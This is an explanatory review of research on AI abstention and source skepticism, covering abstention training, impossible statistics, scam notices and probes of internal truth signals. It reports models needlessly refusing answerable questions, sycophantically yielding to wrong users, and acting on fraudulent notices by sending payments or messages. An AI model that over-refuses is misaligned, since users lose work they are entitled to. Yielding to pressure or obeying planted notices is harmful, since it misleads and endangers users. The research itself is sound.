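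The researchers then tested whether abstention depended on the wording of the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and tested it on prompts without the instruction. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had apparently learned to abstain only when the instruction was present. The researchers describe this test in only a few sentences, and other training mixtures might work better, but the failure is striking because it required no change in the subject or type of question. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question.

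Wording also matters for models without such training. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about more than 60,000 plausible terms and names that don't exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Six widely used small models wrongly treated them as real 16% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33% of the time when asked what they meant. For Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a sample of invented technical terms, the figures were 3% and 35%. Students also have trouble spotting false premises when nobody asks them to look for a flaw.

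### New subjects and new kinds of question

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) is the main test of whether abstention carries over to other material. It combines existing sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, history and ethics. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, are subjective, or leave out necessary information. Kirichenko's team found that mainstream models often answer such questions anyway, and that training models to reason makes this worse.

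Training in mathematics can also have the opposite effect if it rewards abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, c for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The model should then answer when its chance of being right is above c, so c is the threshold, like t in the rule above.

In practice this reward is fragile. A model that abstains nearly every time seldom attempts an answer, so it seldom earns the higher reward that would encourage it to try again. One small model trained with c = 0.4 ended up abstaining on all of its training problems. The researchers therefore maximize a different quantity:

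(1 − c) × log(chance of a correct answer) + c × log(chance of avoiding a wrong answer)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that almost never succeeds toward solving problems. Each model was trained at five values of c at once, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing".

On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 79% incorrectly under the boldest instruction and 9% under the most cautious one. The model also solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems under the cautious instruction. It can't have solved more than about 21% under the boldest instruction, so the model lost at least one in seven of its correct answers.

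On AbstentionBench, the same model's F1 score rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.59. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The result suggests that training on mathematics also affected the model's behavior in other subjects, but blanket skepticism can produce a similar score. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains scores 0.67.

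In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report abstention separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 4,600 example answers from eight subjects, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. If a problem was unanswerable, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also correctly explained what was missing. If a problem had an answer, "I don't know" lost the model 1 point, while a wrong answer was not penalized.

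A model that can tell a problem is solvable but can't solve it should therefore guess. This reward teaches a model to recognize flawed questions, which is a narrower skill than saying when it doesn't know an answer. The table shows how often the model said "I don't know" before and after both stages of training. Only the last three sets were absent from the training data.

| Questions | Unanswerable | Answerable |
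|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% |
| Mathematics | 6% → 69% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Biology | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% |
| Reading comprehension | 2.5% → 76% | 23.5% → 29% |
| Medicine | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% |
| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% |
| World knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39% |
| Facts about people and things (new) | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% |
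| Academic exams (new) | 15% → 15% | 5% → 3% |
| South Indian classical music (new) | 40% → 45.5% | 35% → 39% |

The training clearly carried over to the new factual questions, where abstention rose by 25 points when it was appropriate and by 3 when it wasn't. It barely affected exam questions. On South Indian music, the model became slightly more likely to abstain whether or not abstaining was appropriate. Liang and colleagues describe this as transfer of the abstention policy, which seems to overstate the result. Unnecessary abstention rose most on world knowledge, even though the example answers covered it.

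A version of the model trained only with reinforcement learning on mathematics, without the example answers, provides better evidence of transfer between subjects. Across all eight subjects, it abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and on 12.5% of answerable ones, down from 19%. The published averages imply that about a third of these questions were mathematical. Even if the model abstained on every unanswerable mathematics problem, it must have abstained on nearly half of the unanswerable questions in other subjects. But it correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55% after both stages of training, so it may often have detected something unusual without identifying the problem.

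All of these tests included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, so they don't show what the model would do without it. The untrained model also got much of the benefit of training when the prompt included five worked examples. It then abstained on 59% of unanswerable and 23% of answerable questions, compared with 68% and 20% for the fully trained model.

Liang and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. It abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions, compared with 68% for the model trained with the penalty, but also on 36% of answerable ones. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of 1.28 without the penalty and 1.30 with it, so the penalty changed the model's threshold for abstaining but had little effect on its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

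Abstention can also transfer only partly between types of unanswerable question. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers in 2.5% of a general training set with abstentions. They chose the examples they estimated had the most influence on how models handle questions with no known answer or a false premise. Abstention rose most on those two types and much less on subjective questions and questions with missing context. When they rewrote randomly chosen examples instead, the effect was weaker on the two targeted types but spread more to the others. They found no substantial evidence that the models had begun to abstain indiscriminately.

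### When the prompt contains documents

Many products search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This changes the format of the task even if the question stays the same. Zhou and colleagues tested how this affects R-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, using factual questions sorted by whether the model could answer them unaided. They also trained another version on prompts that contained irrelevant documents, where the target was "I don't know" only if the model didn't already know the answer. The table shows how often each version declined to answer. The figures for unknown questions are calculated from the reported overall rates.

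| Training | No documents: known | No documents: unknown | Ten irrelevant documents: known | Ten irrelevant documents: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 36% | 37% |
| R-tuning | 11% | 28% | 68% | 76% |
| With irrelevant documents | 4% | 17% | 27% | 58% |

Irrelevant documents made the untrained model decline known and unknown questions about equally often. R-tuning raised both rates but only slightly widened the gap between them. With irrelevant documents, the R-tuned model declined two thirds of the questions it could have answered.

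Practice with irrelevant documents helped considerably, but the model performed worse when the search succeeded. Given one relevant document and nine irrelevant ones, the untrained model declined none of the questions it already knew, the R-tuned model declined 7%, and the model that had practiced with irrelevant documents declined 17%. That model answered correctly or refused justifiably 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the untrained model.

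### Losing the ability to abstain

Developers often fine-tune a general model for a specialty such as medicine or law. Ideally this would make it better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge, at least in its own field. Jung and Gonen tested this by asking three specialized models about invented terms from each model's field.

| Field | General model: answered as if the term were real | Specialized model |
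|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

Two of the three models became worse. MedGemma improved, but judging it fairly would also require knowing how often it abstains on real medical terms. Among the general models that Jung and Gonen tested on both invented and common real terms, those that abstained most on the invented terms also tended to abstain more on the real ones.

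Fine-tuning a model in one domain can also make it worse at abstaining outside that domain. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and separately on medical exam questions, then gave it five general tests of abstention. Its performance on questions with false premises fell substantially during the HotpotQA training, and recovered after only 60 further training steps on data that included "I don't know" answers.

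Shi and colleagues infer that the model could still tell which questions it could answer and had lost only the tendency to express this. They also trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and it still worked well on the fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that some useful signal survived, perhaps one that also contributes to safety refusals. But because the unanswerable questions had false premises, the signal may only indicate that a question is odd, which would not be enough for a model to detect that it has forgotten a fact.

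The fast recovery is harder to interpret, because a model can quickly learn to abstain on everything. The researchers compared several ways of repairing the fine-tuned model, and the next table shows the results averaged over the five tests. The gap is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

| Repair | After HotpotQA: F1 | After HotpotQA: gap | After medical training: F1 | After medical training: gap |
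|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 31 | 0.57 | 35 |
| R-tuning afterward | 0.71 | 33 | 0.67 | 24 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the specialty training | 0.64 | 6 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 0.70 | 40 | 0.70 | 44 |
| Restoring selected neurons | 0.73 | 43 | 0.73 | 46 |

R-tuning after the medical training raised F1 but narrowed the gap, so the model abstained more often and less selectively. Mixing "I don't know" examples into the specialty training did worse, and the resulting model seems to have declined to answer almost every question. On SelfAware, a test with 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions, a model that always abstains would score an F1 of 0.47, and this one scored 0.49 after training in either specialty.

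The most successful repair involved no further training. In the layers that fine-tuning had changed most, Shi and colleagues looked for neurons that mattered for abstention but little for the model's specialty. They restored these neurons' weights to their values from before fine-tuning, with a small correction to fit the rest of the model. This took 256 examples and changed about a fifth of the model's weights. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%, whereas R-tuning lowered it to 27.1%.

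## Training people and models to judge sources

The largest test of whether source skepticism carries over to new subjects took place in schools in Bihar, India's poorest state. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a course on health misinformation with about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. They randomly assigned about half of 583 villages to the course. Students in the other villages learned conversational English, so both groups spent similar amounts of time in class.

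The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over about four months, with homework in between. Students learned about confirmation bias, practiced checking claims, and rehearsed what to say to a relative who passes on a rumor. The teachers taught them to notice emotional language and to ask who would be in a position to know, such as a community health worker for a medical question, but didn't tell them which news outlets to trust.

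In the weeks after the course, students rated the accuracy of eight health stories, half of them false. Only two of the eight had come up in class. Students assigned to the course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones, and the result held when those two stories were excluded. This figure includes students who skipped sessions (the average student attended three of the four).

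The students also became slightly more doubtful of true stories. Amar and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because students in Bihar started out believing nearly everything and well-known Indian news outlets sometimes broadcast falsehoods. The added doubt of true stories didn't last. About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students and asked again about health, and about political stories that had spread during the 2024 election. The course had deliberately avoided politics. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

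| Stories | Telling true from false | Disbelief in false stories | Belief in true stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +0.26 | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Politics (never taught) | +0.31 | +0.31 | −0.01 |

Neither change in belief in true stories is distinguishable from zero. The effect is at least as large for political stories as for health stories, which is the best evidence so far that people can learn skepticism in one subject and use it in another.

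A rough calculation suggests that most of the lasting gain was in telling true health stories from false ones, not in doubting every story more. Blanket skepticism could be hard to see in these numbers, because nearly all students already believed the true stories, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If the course had only made students more willing to reject any story, then by the signal detection formulas, a shift that cut belief in a false story from 55% to 42% would cut belief in a true one only from 97% to 94%. These drops are about 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations, which are closer in size because a standard deviation is small when nearly everyone agrees. At the follow-up, students' belief in true stories had fallen by much less than 0.18 standard deviations. The calculation is rough because students answered on a four-point scale.

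It is less clear whether the students had learned to weigh evidence. They could have done well on both health and politics by noticing that sensational stories passed along by friends are often false, which is a useful but narrower rule. They also improved less at judging the sources themselves. Right after the course, students were 0.21 standard deviations better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and four months later the gain was 0.10. The remaining gain came entirely from distrusting unreliable sources. Trust in reliable ones, such as doctors and government health notices, was if anything slightly lower than in the comparison group.

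Shorter lessons seem to achieve less. In an experiment by Guess and others (2020), people spent a few minutes reading six tips for spotting false news. According to Amar and colleagues, the tips improved discernment by 0.11 standard deviations among urban, English-speaking Indians who used the internet, but had no effect when the researchers delivered them face to face. Trust in mainstream news also fell. People may become warier after a few minutes but need practice to tell true stories from false ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure, since besides being longer, the Bihar course had specially recruited teachers and a government agency's backing.

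### Impossible numbers that look impressive

The Bihar students judged one story at a time, but people who use AI to research a question often need it to combine several sources that disagree. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, then had to give a single estimate.

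In one scenario, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. Three sources give figures that average about 82%. An analyst says 49%, describes a sensible method based on 2,400 accounts, and reports a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossible. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.49 × 0.51/2,400) ≈ 0.010

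so the interval should extend about two percentage points either side of 49%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take a sample of more than ten million.

The other two scenarios have flaws that are harder to spot. In one, a marketing analyst tests an advertising campaign in 14 regions, seven with the ads and seven without. The analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003, but there are only 3,432 ways to choose the seven regions, so the appropriate test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the other, a public health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two noisy measures of disease, when the noise should limit it to about 0.75.

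The researchers first showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked it to review the statistics. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five usually identified the impossible correlation, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 20% of reviews. None caught the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. However, every model also criticized every valid claim. These models can name a specific flaw when asked to look for flaws, which is easier than deciding whether a claim has any.

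To measure how much the analyst influenced a model's estimate in the group chat, Pradhan and Goley used

pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the analyst's figure had no effect on the model's estimate, and a pull of 1 means the estimate matched the analyst's figure. In the customer example, an estimate of 52% has a pull of (52 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.91.

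When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. A careful reader might suspect a typo and still take the method seriously, but would have no good reason to trust the analyst more because of the impossible numbers.

In the customer scenario, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called one interval "suspicious" and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

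Technical language alone had little effect on the models. When the analyst described a method that didn't suit the problem, the claim had hardly more influence than one with no method.

### Do warnings help?

Pradhan and Goley then tried three more instructions. A general request to think critically made no meaningful difference. Asking models to check that each source's statistics were consistent made some of them trust impossible statistics less, but usually lowered trust in valid ones about as much. The last instruction was a checklist of the kinds of flaws used in the experiment, such as a confidence interval too narrow for the sample size. In practice, nobody could write such a list without already knowing what was wrong. The table shows the analyst's pull with and without the checklist, calculated from the reported changes.

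| Model | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

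The checklist helped all six models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap in trust between the two widened in every model, from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, for example. The researchers conclude that even the checklist produced blanket skepticism. It lowered trust in valid statistics in three models, by a lot in Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, but raised it in the other three. It seems that these models can use their statistical knowledge while combining sources, but need to be told quite precisely when to use it.

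Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since, which may check numbers more often without a reminder.

### What the models represent

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 to find out what information the models carry while they read. Probes are simple classifiers, like the one Shi and colleagues used to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one of the three scenarios and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing particular words.

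A probe trained to tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones worked well on new subjects, with an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe trained to tell valid numbers from impossible ones was close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. So both models seem to have a general representation of what competent analysis sounds like, but there is no sign that they have a general representation of whether the numbers are possible.

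When the models saw the analyst's claim alone, number probes separated valid from impossible claims in new subjects much better, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. However, the researchers counted a probe that ranked the claims completely backward as a perfect success, because it still separated the two groups. A probe trained on the impossible correlation, for instance, ranked every valid customer claim as more suspicious than every impossible one. That is evidence that the models represent some difference between the claims, but not that they use the same signal for impossible numbers across subjects. Some of the difference may also be superficial, since the impossible customer claim included a p-value that the valid one lacked.

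OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so the researchers could see when these habits arise. They compared a version trained on example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and two trained further still by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. From the earliest version to the last, the difference in pull between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible numbers grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

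Training a model to reason correctly therefore did very little to make it check numbers someone else supplied. Pradhan and Goley offer a plausible explanation. In published writing, technical language is a fairly good sign of quality and the statistics are almost always consistent, so a model learns a lot from the style and hardly anything from checking the numbers. Reinforcement learning problems also tend to have premises that a model can take for granted. The researchers suggest training models on material with some false premises, but didn't try it.

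### Acting on a notice that the model distrusts

A model may correctly identify a bad source and still follow the source's instructions. *Beyond Belief* tested this with 196 false notices, each matched with a genuine one from the same fictional organization. Some asked for passwords or payments. Others gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. A model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice. The model could submit a form, send a payment, message people or add a calendar event, though none of these actions had real effects.

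The researchers counted a rating of 3 or below as distrust. The table shows how often five models acted on false notices in general, on those they had distrusted, and on both kinds of notice after a short warning about fraud.

| Model | False notices | False notices it distrusted | False notices, after warning | Genuine notices, before and after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% → 78% |
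| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% → 48% |

Compliance often depended more on what the notice asked for than on whether the model believed it. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for a password or payment. But it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, although it rated their credibility at only 1.7 out of 7 on average. In another experiment, adding spelling mistakes and other typical signs of a scam lowered credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by less than 5 percentage points.

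Models acted on notices they distrusted partly because the user had told them what to do. An assistant that doubts a notice may still add an event to a calendar because its user asked, and this is not always a mistake. The scoring also didn't distinguish between models that warned the user when they acted and models that acted without comment. When the user instead forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it as it thought best, models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. But they also carried out far fewer genuine requests, so they hadn't become much more selective.

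The warning had a similar drawback. It told models to check such claims through an official channel before acting, which they could not do. It made their credibility ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones. But d′ for their actions, calculated from the table with the signal detection formulas, fell from 1.78 to 1.43 for Gemini-3.6-Flash and from 1.08 to 0.70 for Llama. By these formulas, the warning made both models more reluctant to act and somewhat worse at choosing when to act.

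### Training models to turn down false notices

The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine counterparts, none of which appeared in the earlier tests. For every false notice, the target response was to take no action and say in a fixed sentence that the message looked false or like a scam. For a genuine notice, the target was the action the user had requested. About 77% of the pairs concerned consumer finance, technology, disasters or health scams, and the rest concerned education, elections and public services.

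As a control, they trained other copies of both models for the same length of time on only genuine notices. This separates the effect of the false notices from the effect of practicing with the tools. They trained the defended and control versions three times each, with a different random starting point and order of examples each time.

The test used 204 real attacks (104 from fact-checking archives and 100 fraudulent text messages) and 203 genuine requests. The next table shows how often each version acted, with and without a question about credibility beforehand.

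| Model and test | Real attacks: untrained | Control | Defended | Genuine requests: untrained | Control | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

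The control models acted on nearly everything, so ordinary practice with tools can make a model easier to fool. Developers who train models only on legitimate requests should probably worry about this.

The training on false notices worked much better than the warning did. In all four tests, the defended model was better than the untrained one at telling attacks from genuine requests. Its d′ was 1.9 to 2.5, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 for the untrained model. These figures are approximate, because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a rate close to 100%. The protection was weaker when nobody asked for a credibility rating. For Llama, it also varied so much between training runs that the data are consistent with no benefit over the control.

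The rating question reduced the defended Gemma's harmful actions from 43.8% to 15.5%, but it also raised the share of genuine requests the model turned down from 1% to 16%. Its d′ was lower with the question, at 2.0, than without it, at about 2.5. The question seems to have made Gemma more cautious without improving its choices.

It is hard to say how far this training transferred. The real attacks differed from the training notices in source and wording, so the models hadn't simply memorized the examples. But the tools were the same, and the genuine notices may have been too easy to recognize. In one training pair, the false notice says that a university is closing and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice says that registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could learn to tell these apart by urgency alone.

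The test had the same weakness. A language model had written the genuine notices, while the attacks came from the real world, so differences in style could have distinguished the two. A harder test would include notices that are both urgent and true, such as a bank's fraud alert or a court's notice of a deadline. A model that had only learned to distrust urgency would reject these.

### Refusing to be corrected

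A skeptical model can also reject true information. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a simulated user disagree with seven models. It used questions that a model answered the same way every time, on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. The user pushed for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong, in otherwise identical wording. The table shows how often models gave in when the user simply disagreed, up to three times and more forcefully each time.

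| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | Accepted a true correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% |

The two GPT-6 models were by far the best at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong, but they also rejected more than half of all true corrections.

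Whether this is too stubborn depends on how often the users who disagree are right. In the initial screening, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave consistent right answers to 1,360 questions and consistent wrong answers to 167. If a user disagreed with all of them, the rates in the table imply that the model would abandon about 38 right answers and correct about 66 wrong ones. When the user instead repeated the answer up to five times, the model switched to the user's answer for 21% of wrong users and 83% of right ones. At those rates, it would abandon about 290 right answers and correct 138 wrong ones. Real users presumably disagree more often when a model is wrong, which is a reason for it to change its answer more readily. The users in the experiment also never offered an argument, so a model could only reconsider the question on its own.

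In some conversations, users who were right cited a real textbook and users who were wrong cited an invented one, so telling real books from invented ones would have helped a model judge whether the user was right. Even so, citations made four of the seven models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to 97% of the wrong users who cited a book and 93% of the right users who did.

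Basta and colleagues also instructed models to treat insistence or claims of expertise as a reason to recheck the answer, and to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported doing so. This is close to what many people would want from a skeptical model. When users claimed expertise, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to 11% of wrong users with the instruction, down from 97% without it. But it also accepted only 38% of true corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna accepted 32% of true corrections, down from 61%, and was not reliably better at telling right users from wrong ones. Across all the kinds of pressure, the instruction improved this ability only for Llama, which had previously agreed with almost everyone.

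The researchers then had the models act as customer support agents. A model was allowed to change the email address on an account only if a system message confirmed that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, however hard an unverified user pushed. They included Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had readily abandoned correct answers. The models in *Beyond Belief* had neither an explicit rule nor any way to verify a notice. A clear rule with a reliable signal may be a better safeguard than a model's general skepticism, at least where developers can anticipate the decision. But this was only one simple scenario, and developers can't write a rule for every source a model reads.

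### Judging a source without being asked

People who had just read about the attack on the fortress often needed a hint before they used it to solve the tumor problem. The models in these experiments needed a similar hint. When asked to review a confidence interval, Claude Opus 4.5 could calculate that it was about 50 times too narrow, but when combining sources it gave that kind of interval nearly as much weight as a valid one.

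Asking a model about credibility can unintentionally prompt it to be more careful. *Beyond Belief* tested untrained models with and without a rating question. Removing the question increased harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, with a 27-point rise for requests involving passwords or payments and a 7-point rise for those about schedules and procedures. Reminding models of the rating they had just given also reduced harmful actions, by 16 points. An evaluation that asks for a rating first will therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

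The Bihar study has the same limitation, because the researchers asked students in the survey to judge whether each story was accurate. They also looked at two choices that didn't involve judging a story. Students could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and could volunteer to counter rumors in their community. The course had no overall effect on these choices, though it had some effect among boys. Neither choice measures skepticism well, since a discerning student may still prefer the magazine. But the study still provides little direct evidence that students used their new skill without being asked.

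The students judged stories better than the comparison group did, though they were no better at defining the biases they had studied. The models, by contrast, could explain a statistical flaw in detail and still fail to act on it. Models may therefore benefit less from further explanation than from practice on tasks with no hint that a source needs checking. The training on false notices was practice of this kind, because none of its examples included a request for a credibility rating. It cut Gemma's harmful actions by more than half even when the test included no such request.

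## What different kinds of doubt share inside a model

Training a model to say "I don't know" might also make it question other people's claims more carefully or refuse more harmless requests. Such side effects are more likely if the model uses the same internal signal for several kinds of doubt. Researchers look for shared signals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word.

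### How a probe works

To build a simple probe for truth, researchers record the activations at one layer while a model reads true and false statements. They then subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

This gives a direction that leads from a typical false statement to a typical true one. A new statement with activations h gets the score

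score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the true side. The second number has no effect because its average was the same for true and false statements.

Researchers test whether two domains share a signal by applying the probe from the first domain to the second without retraining it. An AUC well above 0.5 means the probe still works there, and an AUC near 0 means it ranks the statements backward.

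Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used this method to test whether models have an internal signal about their own knowledge. They recorded the activations of six models just after each read a question, and trained probes to predict whether its answer would be right. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.83 on new trivia. It also worked on which country a city is in (0.88), simple sums (0.84), Olympic medals (0.77) and birth years (0.71). On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its AUC was 0.50, and none of the other models did much better. Perhaps a model's activations don't show whether it will solve a problem with several steps until it starts working on it.

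Some of the models occasionally answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. The probe scored these questions even lower than the ones the models got wrong, so abstention seems to correlate with the same signal.

The result of a transfer test can depend on which layer of the model is tested. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes almost always ranked false sentences containing "not" above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked these sentences well. Someone who tested only an early layer might have concluded that the model has no general signal for truth.

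### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B as it answered multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They found a direction for confidence by comparing its activations on questions where it was more and less sure. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they steered it toward low confidence and on 7.0% when they steered it toward high confidence, so these activations do affect abstention. But the researchers measured confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction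 may partly represent a readiness to abstain.

Steering mostly changed how cautious the model was. When pushed toward low confidence, the model was much more willing to abstain, but it wasn't very good at choosing when. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 53.7% with the strongest push toward high confidence. If steering didn't change the answers themselves, about 51% of the answers it withheld only under the low-confidence push would have been right.

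Stated confidence may draw on some of the same information. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models they analyzed, even after accounting for answer probabilities. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model already represents its confidence when it finishes an answer, before anyone has asked for a figure, and retrieves it later.

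But shared information doesn't guarantee that training will transfer. Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between rating one answer and comparing two questions. They cite research suggesting that people's metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, is partly general and partly specific to the task or subject, and the same may be true of models.

Probes also can't show that training would strengthen a signal. If a probe's AUC rose after a model was trained to be skeptical, that wouldn't prove the model's sense of truth had improved. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows problems with that inference. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes on one set of questions to tell the two copies' activations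 apart. On exam questions from seven other subjects, the probes had an AUC above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the fifth. But when Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so a probe can work on new subjects and still depend on wording.

The other problem is that any fine-tuning leaves traces that probes can detect. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of model copies on random sets of examples that had nothing to do with honesty, and probes could distinguish these copies almost perfectly too. To show that skepticism training had strengthened a particular signal, a researcher would need to compare the model with one fine-tuned for the same length of time on something else.

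### Facts, fiction and flattery

A model that can recognize false claims in one subject may be using a signal for truth in general or one that applies only to that subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both kinds, along with signals that apply to several subjects but not all.

A probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five types of statement worked well on the others. The types were definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction (such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor), and ethics. The probe trained on definitions, for instance, had an AUC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

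The same probes did little better than chance (AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model agrees with a user against its own answer. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers compared these cases with ones in which the expert endorsed the model's original answer and the model kept it.

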